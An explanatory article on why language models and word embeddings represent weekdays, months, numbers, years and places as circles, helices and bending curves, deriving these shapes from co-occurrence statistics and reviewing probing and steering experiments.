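# Why neural networks represent some concepts as circles, helices and curves

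## What are the circles, helices and ripples found inside trained networks?

A neural network represents each word, number or image as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers whose values result from training. When researchers plot the vectors for a set of related items, the points often form a recognisable shape. The months form a loop in calendar order, whole numbers form a helix, the years of the twentieth century follow a curve that bends back and forth as it advances, and place names form a rough map. Nobody programmed these shapes in, and they recur across networks of different designs.

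### Vectors, components and probes

Language models read text in units called tokens, which are usually words or fragments of words. An embedding is the vector a model assigns to a word or token. An activation is the vector the network holds for a token at a given layer while it processes a text, so the activation for "Monday" differs from one sentence to the next. In Mistral 7B, an openly available language model with 32 layers, each activation has 4,096 numbers.

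To visualise vectors with so many dimensions, researchers usually use principal components, which are the directions along which the vectors vary most, in decreasing order of variance. For example, they can take seven vectors, one for each day of the week, subtract their average, and keep only the coordinates along two components. In an idealised case, day k (with Monday as 0) lands at (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)), and the days form a regular heptagon on a circle of radius 1.

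The Gram matrix, the table of dot products between every pair of vectors, describes the same heptagon without a plot. Here each day's vector has a dot product of 1 with itself, about 0.62 with its neighbours, −0.22 with days two away and −0.90 with days three away. The table fixes the shape up to rotation and reflection, so a theory that predicts the table also predicts the shape. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) compares predicted and observed Gram matrices for months and years.

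A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a property from a model's vectors. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) stacked the activations for thousands of place names into a matrix A, put the true latitudes and longitudes into a matrix Y, and found the weights W that minimise ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖², where the last term penalises large weights. They then tested the probe on names it had not seen. A good score doesn't prove that the model contains a map, because if the model merely had a separate direction for each country, the probe could construct the map by combining those directions with suitable weights. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore withheld whole countries from the probe's training data. For the largest model, the probe's error more than doubled but stayed far below chance level.

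A linear probe can succeed even when the vectors lie on a curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps count of the characters in a line of text. A linear probe recovered the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is a perfect fit. Yet the average vectors for the counts from 1 to 150 traced a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance took six principal components.

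A representation manifold is the curve or surface on which the vectors for a continuous or cyclic concept lie. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) formalizes this idea by treating a concept as a set of values with a distance between them (for dates, the shorter way round the year) and assuming that values and vector directions match one to one, with no jumps. Under these assumptions, a concept shaped like an interval gives a curve, a cyclic concept gives a loop, and a concept with only seven separate values gives seven separate points. The theory allows the curve to bend. When Modell and colleagues plotted Mistral's weekday and month vectors in three components instead of the usual two, the loops wove up and down through the third, so "circle" here means a closed loop that looks round from one side.

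### The discovery of the weekday and month circles

Since 2022, researchers have found circles in small networks trained only on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). Many researchers assumed that general-purpose language models instead represent each concept as a single direction, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. It lists *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025, first circulated in 2024) as a counterexample to the strong version.

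Engels and colleagues searched with sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. A sparse autoencoder spreads many similar dictionary entries around a circle, because spanning it with only two would require both to be active for almost every point, which the training penalty discourages. Grouping entries that point in similar directions should therefore gather those that belong to the same circle. The researchers rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the result.

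In GPT-2 small, researchers sorted roughly 25,000 entries from layer 7 into 1,000 groups and inspected about half of the groups by eye. Three groups showed ordered circular arrangements: weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century. Modell and colleagues later showed that the same years form an open curve when viewed in three components. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the researchers found the weekdays and months again, but no other obvious circles among some 2,000 groups. The circle usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component tracked how strongly the feature was present, which makes the full shape closer to a cone. In Mistral, tokens for "weekend" also fell between Saturday and Sunday, and tokens for "winter" fell between December and January.

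A round plot does not settle whether a feature is truly two-dimensional, since any two unrelated features drawn against each other will also fill a plane. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into parts a and b that meet either of two conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might behave this way.
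- The feature is a mixture of two distributions that do not overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions. A set of dog breeds, each with its own direction and never present together, is an example.

A feature is irreducible if no combination of rotation and shift can split it. A feature whose points are spread evenly around a circle is irreducible for two reasons. However the axes are turned, the horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the vertical one, so the coordinates are never independent. No part of the circle is straight either, since a line meets it in at most two points.

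Real data satisfy neither condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test with two measurements. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, and the mixture index is the largest share of points that a narrow straight band can cover. A high separability index and a low mixture index both count in favour of irreducibility. GPT-2's weekday group scored 0.95 bits on separability and 0.475 on mixture. In a ranking of 1,000 groups that combined the two scores, weekdays came 9th, months 28th and years 15th, but combining the scores differently put months 105th. The scores could therefore narrow a search, but a person still had to recognise the calendar groups. The definition is also purely statistical, so it does not test whether the network treats the circle as one unit.

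The word "linear" caused some confusion. The circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a flat two-dimensional subspace, but it contradicts the claim that one direction per concept is enough.

### Other shapes

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) fitted a generalised helix to three language models' representations of the numbers from 0 to 99. The helix combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. Years form a curve that bends through several dimensions, although time has only one, and Karkada and colleagues call these bends ripples. Places form a map-like sheet, and Gurnee and Tegmark could read latitude and longitude from it in Meta's Llama-2 models. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, describes cases outside language, including colours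 in image models and the tree of life in a model trained on genomes.

### Why a circle is more than a picture

The months need only one coordinate, the time of year, but the circle takes up two linear dimensions. As a result, averaging the vectors for two opposite months, such as January and July, gives the centre of an ideal circle, which is equally far from all twelve months and represents none of them. If the model had placed the months evenly along a straight line, the average of January and July would be April, but December would be the farthest month from January.

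In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, overwrote the activation at layer 28 and recorded the answer probabilities. They moved the activation in 50 steps from one day's average to another's, either straight across the interior or along a smooth curve fitted through all seven averages. Along the curve, probability passed through the intervening days in order. Along the straight path, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and in some of their tasks unrelated tokens were more probable than every valid answer near the midpoint. Distances along the curve also correlated more strongly with differences between the model's output distributions than straight-line distances did (0.99 against 0.89 for weekdays, and 0.89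 against 0.53 for months).

A circle can have an empty centre without having a continuous rim. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the steering in the same model at layer 2, far from the output. The model's behaviour now hardly changed near each weekday and switched quickly in between, which suggests seven separate states arranged in a circle.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for anything that might occupy the arcs between days. Time of day was the obvious candidate, because Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shift Mistral's vector towards the previous day. Gupta and colleagues saw the same shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while adjacent days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about rain moved the vector about as far. Uncertainty between two days did not fill the arcs either. Prompts that split confidence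 evenly between two days shortened the vector's radius by 21 to 27%, but the vector stayed in line with one of the two days.

This evidence is fairly strong for weekday names in the models tested, but it is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Days are discrete, as Gupta and colleagues point out, so a concept such as colour may behave differently. Their sample of natural text contained only excerpts ending in the name of a day, so it excluded words like "weekend", which did fall between two days in Mistral. Together, the weekday experiments support a set of points in cyclic order around an empty middle, and the analyst adds the smooth line through them.

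### Shape, origin and use

What shape is present, what produced it, and whether the model uses it are separate questions, though discussions of these figures tend to conflate them. Finding a shape does not establish that the model uses it. GPT-2 has circles for weekdays and months, yet Engels and colleagues found that it solved only 8 of 49 sums with weekdays and 10 of 144 with months, where random guessing would get about 7 and 12. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B have similar circles and, according to the same researchers' intervention experiments, do calculate with them.

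A claim about a representation's shape needs to specify the model, layer and set of inputs, as Lee and colleagues insist for linear representations generally. For example, the weekday ring behaved smoothly at layer 28 but in steps at layer 2 of the same model. Showing that a model uses a representation requires an intervention because, as Gurnee and Tegmark point out, decoding a coordinate from a model does not show that the model relies on it.

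Origin is the hardest to establish, because evidence on the other two questions is easily mistaken for evidence on this one. A circle may help a model with calendar arithmetic but have formed for another reason. Karkada and colleagues find the month loop even in simple word embeddings, which learn only from which words appear near each other and never have to do arithmetic.

Researchers have proposed four main explanations. Karkada and colleagues trace the shapes to regularities in how often words occur together. For example, how often two months co-occur depends on the interval between them, and the geometry follows from this. A second explanation is the symmetry of the task being learned. On this view, a network trained to add around a cycle acquires circles because the problem itself is cyclic. A third explanation is economy. Gurnee and colleagues propose, for character counts, that a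 curve keeps many values distinguishable while using few dimensions, and related arguments concern the economical use of weights. Finally, the structure of the prompt may be responsible. When a model reads a text generated by a random walk over a grid of words, its activations for those words can form a grid.

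## Why do the months form a circle in a model trained only on text?

Karkada and colleagues derive the month loop in simple word embeddings, such as those the word2vec algorithm learns, from word counts alone. They first connect the counts to the vectors, a step that works for any set of words. They then add an assumption about the months that lets them calculate the shape by hand.

### Counting which words occur together

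Karkada and colleagues took the November 2023 English Wikipedia and kept only its 25,000 most frequent words, which left 2.72 billion words of text. They counted a pair whenever two words appeared within 16 places of each other, and gave closer pairs more weight, so adjacent words counted 16 times as much as words 16 places apart. Dividing the weighted count for words i and j by the total weight gives P_ij, the weighted share of all pairs that consist of those two words. Summing P_ij over all j gives P_i, the overall frequency of word i.

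If two words had nothing to do with each other, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The co-occurrence matrix M* records how far each pair departs from that:

M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

The numerator is the observed value minus the chance value, and the denominator is their average. Each entry lies between −2 and 2. It is zero for unrelated words and positive for words that co-occur more often than chance.

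M* is close to an older measure called pointwise mutual information, which is log(P_ij / P_i P_j). For two words that co-occur twice as often as chance, M* is 0.67 and the logarithm is 0.69. The two measures differ only by a third-order term, so the difference is noticeable only for pairs that co-occur far more or far less often than chance. At ten times the chance rate, M* is 1.64 and the logarithm is 2.30. For words that never appear together, M* is −2 and the logarithm is minus infinity. M* is more convenient because it is bounded, and fitting vectors to a table by least squares works badly when some entries are enormous.

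### From counts to vectors

Word2vec adjusts its vectors so that words that often occur together have large dot products and unrelated words have small ones. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) replaced the quantity that word2vec minimises with a simpler approximation, its fourth-order Taylor expansion. The simplified algorithm trained and performed much like the original. It also has an exact solution, because it amounts to finding vectors whose dot products match M* as closely as possible. That means minimising ‖WWᵀ − M*‖², where W has one row per word and d columns, one for each dimension of the vectors.

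The solution uses the eigenvectors of M*. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. Each eigenvector of M* assigns a number to every word in the vocabulary, so we can treat it as a pattern over the vocabulary. Its eigenvalue measures how much of the table that pattern accounts for. Adding all the patterns, each multiplied by its eigenvalue, gives back M*.

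With only d columns to work with, W cannot usually reproduce the whole table. A standard theorem of linear algebra (due to Eckart, Young and Mirsky) establishes that the best approximation keeps the d patterns with the largest positive eigenvalues. If φ_μ is the μ-th of these patterns and λ_μ its eigenvalue, then word i has the coordinate

W_iμ = √λ_μ · φ_μ(i)

The square root appears because a dot product uses each coordinate twice, once for each word. The eigenvectors are therefore the axes of the embedding, and the model learns them one at a time during training.

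WWᵀ can never have a negative eigenvalue, yet roughly half of the eigenvalues of M* on Wikipedia are negative. The real word2vec learns two vectors per word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context. This lets its word vectors include the patterns with negative eigenvalues too, each scaled by the square root of the eigenvalue's absolute value. Karkada and colleagues prove their results on the months for this case as well, but they make their numerical predictions from the simpler WWᵀ theory. They acknowledge that this usually gets the overall size of the embedding wrong, although it predicts the relative sizes of the components correctly.

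### Translation symmetry

A computer can find the eigenvectors of any table of counts, but in general there is no formula for them. The months are an exception because their counts approximately obey translation symmetry, meaning that the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the number of months separating them. January and February, for instance, co-occur about as much as November and December. Karkada and colleagues write the assumption as

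P_ij = P_i P_j · C̃(distance between i and j)

where they measure distance the shorter way round the year, so that December and January are neighbours. Some months can still be more common than others, because P_i and P_j absorb the difference. It follows that the entries of M* for pairs of months also depend only on distance. The function that gives the entry for each distance is the kernel, C.

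One can easily check the assumption by grouping the month pairs by interval and seeing how much the entries vary within each group. On Wikipedia, the average entry falls as the interval grows, following an exponential curve wrapped around the year. The curve has to wrap because a text that mentions April and January may mean the January before that April, the January after it, or one in another year. The curve fits poorly only on the diagonal, which holds each month's co-occurrence with itself.

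In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) repeated the check on text8, a much smaller extract of Wikipedia with 17 million words. They replaced every entry with the average for its interval and found that the averages explained 87% of the variance. The symmetry is therefore a good approximation, though individual pairs deviate from it.

### Why the eigenvectors are waves

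If the table's rows and columns both list the twelve months in calendar order, translation symmetry means that each row is the previous row shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. This makes the table a circulant matrix. All circulant matrices of a given size share the same eigenvectors, the Fourier modes.

To see why, number the months from 0 to 11 and give month j the value cos(θj), where θ = 2πk/12 and k is a whole number, so that the wave completes k full cycles in a year. Multiplying the matrix by this pattern replaces each month's value with a weighted sum of all the months' values, with weights that depend only on distance. The two months at distance m from month j always receive the same weight, C(m), and their values add up to

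cos(θ(j + m)) + cos(θ(j − m)) = 2 cos(θm) · cos(θj)

The result is the value at month j multiplied by 2 cos(θm), a factor that doesn't depend on j. The same holds at every distance, so the whole sum is the original wave multiplied by a constant, which makes the wave an eigenvector. For a cycle with an odd number of items n, the eigenvalue is

λ_k = C(0) + 2[C(1) cos(2πk/n) + C(2) cos(4πk/n) + …]

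with one term for each distance up to (n − 1)/2. For an even number such as twelve, the largest distance counts once instead of twice, because only one month is six months away from any other.

The same calculation for sin(θj) gives the same factor, so the sine and cosine waves of one frequency share an eigenvalue. The embedding scales both waves by the square root of that eigenvalue. This equal scaling makes the figure a circle, since unequal scaling would produce an ellipse.

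For the months, the eigenvectors are a constant pattern, five sine and cosine pairs, and a pattern that alternates between +1 and −1. The usual subtraction of the average vector removes the constant pattern. Month j then has the coordinates

√(2/12) · (√λ₁ cos(2πj/12), √λ₁ sin(2πj/12), √λ₂ cos(4πj/12), √λ₂ sin(4πj/12), …)

This is the one-dimensional case of Karkada and colleagues' Proposition 1, which also covers periodic grids with more dimensions. The first two coordinates place the months on a circle in calendar order. The next two place them on a smaller circle that they go round twice a year, so January and July coincide there. Plotting the large circle with one coordinate of the small one gives a loop that rises and falls twice, a saddle shape that researchers have nicknamed the Pringle. Modell and colleagues observed the same rise and fall in Mistral's month vectors.

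### An illustration with seven weekdays

The following numbers are invented to show how the calculation works. Suppose the kernel for the days of the week is 1 for a day with itself, 0.5 for adjacent days, 0.2 for days two apart and 0.1 for days three apart. For the slowest wave (k = 1), the formula gives

λ₁ = 1 + 2[0.5 × 0.623 + 0.2 × (−0.223) + 0.1 × (−0.901)] ≈ 1.354

The other two frequencies work the same way:

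| Cycles per week (k) | Angle from one day to the next | Eigenvalue | Radius of the circle | Share of centred variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51° | 1.354 | 0.62 | 62% |
| 2 | 103° | 0.542 | 0.39 | 25% |
| 3 | 154° | 0.304 | 0.29 | 14% |

The seven days thus occupy three circles in six dimensions, and a plot of the first two principal components shows only the largest circle. The three circles' contributions to the dot product of Monday and Tuesday add up to 0.129, which is the original 0.5 minus the 0.371 that centring removes from every entry. Together, the three circles therefore reproduce the kernel exactly.

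The slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue because the kernel falls with distance. Along a slow wave, neighbouring days have similar values, so the largest weights multiply positive cosines and add to the eigenvalue. The negative cosines belong to days far apart, where the weights are small. Along the fastest wave, neighbouring days have nearly opposite values, so the largest weight multiplies a negative cosine and reduces the eigenvalue.

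If the kernel did not fall with distance, the points would still lie on circles, but the days could be out of order. Suppose that days three apart co-occurred most (0.5), followed by adjacent days (0.2) and days two apart (0.1). The largest eigenvalue would then belong to k = 2, and Monday's neighbours on the leading circle would be Thursday and Friday. Translation symmetry explains why the months form a circle, but for them to appear in calendar order, nearby months must also co-occur more.

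The example also helps show how much the poor fit on the diagonal matters. Raising every diagonal entry by the same amount raises every eigenvalue by that amount, so the eigenvectors stay in the same order, as Karkada and colleagues argue. But their shares of the variance change. If a weekday's co-occurrence with itself were 2 instead of 1, the largest circle would hold 45% of the centred variance instead of 62%.

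### Predicting the size of each circle

For the wrapped exponential kernel, Karkada and colleagues derive the sizes in closed form, in a result they call Corollary 2. They treat the year as an interval of length 2 and let σ stand for the distance over which co-occurrence fades. When the words are many and closely spaced, the variance along each axis of the k-th circle is proportional to

2σ / (1 + π²k²σ²)

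The variance of the kth circle always decreases as k grows. If co-occurrence fades slowly with the distance between months, the first circle has up to four times the variance of the second. If it fades almost immediately, the two variances are nearly equal, and the months would no longer look like a single circle.

Real counts from the text8 data approximately follow this pattern. Storan and colleagues found that the four largest eigenvalues for the months were 2.17, 1.59, 0.88 and 0.76. The first two belong to the once-a-year wave and the next two to the twice-a-year wave. On average, the first pair is about 2.3 times as large as the second, within the range the formula allows. Perfect symmetry would make the two eigenvalues in each pair equal, but 2.17 is well above 1.59, so the measured loop is slightly elliptical, about 17% longer in one direction than in the other.

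Similar mathematics appeared earlier in work on how children acquire concepts. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analysed deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices. The networks learned to predict the features of items, and the researchers generated those features from a graph in which nearby items tend to share them. When the graph was a ring, the similarities between items formed a circulant matrix, and the network's internal representation consisted of Fourier modes ordered from the lowest frequency to the highest. The square-root scaling also appears in that paper.

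Saxe and colleagues also solved for the course of training. A mode's learning time is roughly inversely proportional to its strength, so a network trained on a ring learns the broad circle before the finer waves. However, they built the ring into their artificial data. Karkada and colleagues add evidence that ordinary text contains a ring, and give a derivation that starts from word counts.

### How well the prediction fits

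Karkada and colleagues compared the predicted shape and Gram matrix of the months with word embeddings they made from their Wikipedia counts and with activations from Gemma 2 2B, an open Google language model with two billion parameters. They gave Gemma the prompt "The month of the year is", followed by a month, and recorded the activation at the last token. Gemma was the only large language model they tested on the months. They also tested EmbeddingGemma, a smaller model that turns whole passages into vectors, but only on the names of US states.

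In both cases the months formed a loop in the right order, and the Gram matrix had the predicted bands, with high values near the diagonal and in the corners where December meets January. The researchers also treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word. The 365 dates traced a nearly continuous loop. On other pairs of components, they followed the looping curves that sine waves of different frequencies produce.

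The agreement in these comparisons is mainly visual, but Storan and colleagues also measured it for their text8 embeddings. They rotated the predicted circles to align as closely as possible with the actual vectors, then computed the cosine of the angle between the predicted and actual vectors for each month, where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the names of the months. The typical step from one month to the next was 31° on the first circle and 66° on the second, while the theory predicts 30° and 60°.

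*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) also shows the months arranged in order around a circle in a small, two-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models). The researchers trained it to report which words had occurred so far in a text.

The word "May" does not fit the pattern because a static embedding has only one vector for each spelling, so the month shares its vector with the verb in "it may rain". Karkada and colleagues therefore left May out when they computed the principal components of their word embeddings. In text8, "may" occurs about six times as often as the other months. When Storan and colleagues kept only the occurrences of "may" that refer to the month, the average cosine rose from 0.90 to the 0.96 reported above.

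This exception supports the theory more than it damages it. May's place in the calendar is the same, but its co-occurrence statistics are different, and its vector reflects them. In Gemma, May stayed out of place through all the layers when the prompt was only the month's name. When the prompt began with "The month of the year is", the distortion faded from layer to layer and the months' arrangement became more circular. That improvement comes from how the model uses context, so a theory based on one fixed vector per word cannot explain it.

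### Deleting the evidence

Month embeddings can form a circle even without data on how often the months co-occur with each other. Karkada and colleagues tested this with their 25,000-word vocabulary by setting P_ij equal to P_i P_j for every pair of months. This makes all 144 entries in the month block of M* zero, as if the months had no connection to one another. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings. The months, again with May left out of the principal components, still formed a circle in calendar order. Their Gram matrix also closely matched the deleted month-month co-occurrences.

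The paper's abstract describes this as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but the experiment edited the matrix instead. Deleting whole sentences would also have changed how often each month appears near other words, whereas editing the matrix left those counts unchanged.

The derivation so far cannot explain the result. It starts from the month block, which is now all zeros and so contains no waves. It also assumes that the embedding has enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table. With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, an embedding has to approximate the table by its strongest patterns. The twelve-by-twelve block of zeros is too small to be one of them, so the approximation fills it in from the rest of the table.

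### A season shared by many words

The information that fills the hole comes from other words that vary with the time of year. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" do the reverse. Karkada and colleagues model this with a latent variable, meaning a quantity that influences the text without being written in it. Here it is the time of year t, which runs through a cycle of length T. Each seasonal word i has a favourite time t_i, and its probability rises and falls around that time:

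P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − t_i))

The function g has its peak at zero, declines symmetrically on both sides and averages out to zero over the year. The model assumes that, once the time of year is fixed, the presence of one word has no further influence on the presence of another. Averaging over the year then gives

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) · (1 + K̃(t_i − t_j))

where K̃(Δ) is the average of g(u) · g(u + Δ) over the year. The co-occurrence of two words depends only on how far apart their favourite times are. Translation symmetry, which was an assumption in the earlier derivation, is a consequence here, and it extends from the twelve months to every seasonal word.

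As a simple example, suppose each word's frequency follows a cosine wave over the year, 50% above its average at its peak and 50% below it half a year later. K̃ is then 0.125 · cos(2πΔ/T). Two words that peak at the same time co-occur 12.5% more often than chance, and two that peak half a year apart co-occur 12.5% less often. The effect is weak for any single pair, but thousands of words follow the same pattern.

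The eigenvalue of a wave is a sum over all the words that take part in it, so it grows in proportion to their number, N. In the illustration, the eigenvalue of the once-a-year wave is about 0.0625 × N, or 62.5 for 1,000 seasonal words. Deleting the block for twelve evenly spaced months removes a piece whose largest eigenvalue is only 0.75. In general, since no entry of M* exceeds 2 in size, the deleted block can stretch a vector by a factor of at most 24, however large the vocabulary.

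Weyl's theorem limits how far a change to a matrix, such as this deletion, can shift its eigenvalues, and the Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far it can turn the eigenvectors. The limit on turning is roughly the size of the change divided by the gap between the eigenvalue and the others. The eigenvalue gaps between pairs of waves also grow with N, so the deletion matters less as the number of seasonal words increases. In the illustration, the change is about 1% of the gap, so the eigenvectors would tilt by about that proportion.

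The definition of an eigenvector also gives an intuitive reason. A word's position along a wave is the sum of all the words' positions, weighted by its row of M* and divided by the eigenvalue. The deletion removes only twelve terms from the sum for "December". Its row still has entries for 24,988 other words, including "ski", and these pull "December" to the winter side of the circle.

Real words have many meanings besides their season, which could disrupt the pattern. An extended version of the model therefore gives each word yes-or-no attributes, such as singular or plural, in addition to the time of year it is most associated with. If season and attributes affect co-occurrence independently, the eigenvectors divide into separate groups, and the seasonal waves remain unchanged in their own subspace. Independence is a strong assumption about language, but the deletion test used real text,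 where the assumption was not guaranteed to hold.

### Testing the explanation with helper words

If the months get their positions from other seasonal words, a few of those words should be enough to rebuild the circle. Karkada and colleagues ranked words by how strongly their vectors aligned with a particular time of year and chose ten strongly seasonal ones. They then made embeddings from a table containing only those ten words and the twelve months, with the month block still set to zero. The months formed a circle in the right order, this time with May included. With the 100 most seasonal words, the reconstruction was very close to the original.

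As a control, they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", whose use hardly varies over the year. The months then came out in no clear order, so not just any set of extra words produces a ring. Adding words drawn at random from the vocabulary did reduce the error, perhaps because some of them are mildly seasonal, but more slowly than adding seasonal words.

The test with ten words also goes further than the theorem, which proves robustness in the limit where seasonal words vastly outnumber the deleted entries. In this small table, the deleted block makes up almost 30% of the entries, and the circle survives because the ten words are unusually seasonal. The researchers selected these words by comparing them with the month vectors, so the experiment shows that strongly seasonal words are enough to produce the circle, but not how much each word contributes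 in ordinary training.

Karkada and colleagues point to a parallel in earlier research on word analogies, such as subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" to get a vector near "queen". Those analogies also hold when researchers remove every sentence that contains both words of a pair. In both cases, the relation between a few words depends on which other words they appear with, across the whole vocabulary.

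### From word embeddings to language models

The proofs apply to word embeddings. A language model such as Gemma differs because it predicts the next token, passes its activations through many nonlinear layers and gives the same word different vectors in different contexts. No theorem in this work shows that its activations must factorise M*, so their resemblance to the prediction is an empirical finding. The deletion test and the control with number words have been run only on word embeddings. A comparable test for a language model would require retraining it on text with altered seasonal statistics.

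Gemma's circle matches what co-occurrence would produce, but the match alone can't show that co-occurrence produced it. Unlike a word embedding algorithm, a language model learns to answer questions about dates, and that task could favour a circle independently of co-occurrence.

There are still reasons to expect a connection. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn simple statistics, such as which pairs of words occur together, before more complicated ones, so later learning may build on an existing geometry. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) offers a possible mechanism. Attention is the part of a transformer that adds information from other tokens to the current token's vector. The study averaged the effect of attention over a large body of text and found that this average correlates strongly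 with co-occurrence statistics. The averages also described much of how each word's typical vector changes from layer to layer, as well as the path a model follows early in training. If attention on average mixes each word with the words that usually surround it, then a transformer's vector for "December" will also contain some information from "ski".

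## Why are the representations of years and places curved when they do not repeat?

The years from 1700 to 2020 do not form a cycle, but their vectors still bend, much as those of the months do. Karkada and colleagues explain this with the same counts, kernel and eigenvectors as before. The only difference is that the sequence now has two ends.

### Why a long sequence cannot stay straight

Suppose that an embedding reproduces M* exactly. The dot product of two years that are d years apart is then C(d), and the dot product of a year with itself is C(0). The squared distance between the two vectors is therefore

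‖w_i − w_j‖² = 2(C(0) − C(d))

If the years were equally spaced on a straight line, the squared distance between two years d apart would grow as d². It cannot keep growing this way, because C(d) cannot fall indefinitely. If C is never negative, the squared distance never exceeds 2C(0).

The following figures are calculated from these definitions, not taken from a published result. For 100 consecutive years, with C(0) = 1 and C never negative, the first and last years can be at most √2 apart. If the years were equally spaced along a straight line, neighbouring years could therefore be at most about 0.014 apart. But if co-occurrence fades exponentially on a ten-year scale, so that C(d) = exp(−d/10), neighbouring years are √(2(1 − e^(−0.1))) ≈ 0.44 apart, about thirty times that limit. The 99 steps then form a path about 43 units long whose ends are only 1.41 apart, so the path has to bend.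 Allowing negative values of C raises the limit for each straight step to only 0.020, because the dot product of two vectors of equal length cannot fall below −C(0).

The years would form a straight line only if co-occurrence dropped by a larger amount with each additional year of separation. An exponential kernel instead falls steeply over the first few years and then levels off, so years that are 90 apart co-occur almost as often as years that are 80 apart.

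### The shape of an open curve

The derivation for the months relied on every month having neighbours on both sides. The year 1700 has none before it in the set, so the table of years is not circulant and the waves with whole numbers of cycles are no longer its eigenvectors. Karkada and colleagues' Proposition 3 finds the correct ones for an exponential kernel. It places the first year at x = −1 and the last at x = 1, and treats the years as so closely spaced that sums become integrals. Before the average vector is subtracted, the eigenvectors are the functions φ that satisfy

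∫ exp(−|x − y|/σ) φ(y) dy = λφ(x)

Subtracting σ² times the exponential's second derivative from the exponential gives zero everywhere except at its peak. Applying the same operation to both sides of the equation therefore removes the integral and leaves φ″ = −k²φ, whose solutions are sines and cosines. The eigenvalue is λ = 2σ/(1 + σ²k²), the same formula as for the months.

A ring and an open interval allow different frequencies k. On a ring, a wave has to meet itself after a full turn, so it completes a whole number of cycles. On an open interval, the kernel ties the slope of the wave at each end to its height there. Sines meet this condition if tan k = −σk. Cosines must also average to zero once the mean vector is subtracted, which gives tan k = k/(1 + σ(1 + σ)k²). In general, the solutions are not whole numbers of cycles, and no sine has the same frequency as a cosine.

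For the invented century above, the ten-year scale corresponds to σ = 0.2. Solving the two conditions gives these leading components:

| Component | Wave | Cycles over the century | Share of centred variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sine | 0.84 | 19% |
| 2 | cosine | 1.22 | 15% |
| 3 | sine | 1.74 | 11% |
| 4 | cosine | 2.16 | 9% |

Plotting two of these components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the path of a point that oscillates at one frequency horizontally and another vertically. Components 1 and 2 produce an open loop, with 1950 opposite the gap. The later components are higher harmonics of the same pattern, and their faster waves appear as ripples when researchers add a third axis. These harmonics matter in this example because the first two components capture only about a third of the variance.

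A flat plot can also distort distances. The first component completes more than half a cycle, so it turns back before either end of the century. In the plot of components 1 and 2, 1900 and 1999 are less than half as far apart as 1920 and 1980. In the full space, the two distances are almost identical.

Karkada and colleagues tested the prediction on the years from 1700 to 2020. They estimated the kernel from Wikipedia counts and compared the resulting curves with word embeddings. Because M* is negative for some pairs of years, they first shifted the counts by a constant. Subtracting the average vector should remove this shift. The embeddings followed the predicted Lissajous curves on several pairs of components. The researchers judged the match by eye, as in most of the comparisons for the months, but they had fitted the kernel to the counts, not to the curves.

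The main departures from the theory are small kinks at the years of the two World Wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that those years do not co-occur with their neighbours in the usual way. The deviation at "May" also matches unusual co-occurrence counts. The activations of Gemma 2 2B for prompts such as "In the year 1776" also formed an open curve, but with an extra pattern that the theory does not include. Gemma processes years digit by digit, and years with the same final digits, such as 1735 and 1835, had similar vectors.

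### The horseshoe effect

Statisticians knew this shape from multidimensional scaling long before it was found in language models. Multidimensional scaling places items in a few dimensions so that the distances between them match a table of dissimilarities as closely as possible. Like principal component analysis, it relies on finding the eigenvectors of a centred table. When the items have a hidden order, the plot often bends into a horseshoe. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, trace the discovery to David Kendall's work in 1970 on arranging archaeological finds in order. Ecologists see horseshoes when species change gradually with altitude or distance from water, and psychologists call this the Guttman effect.

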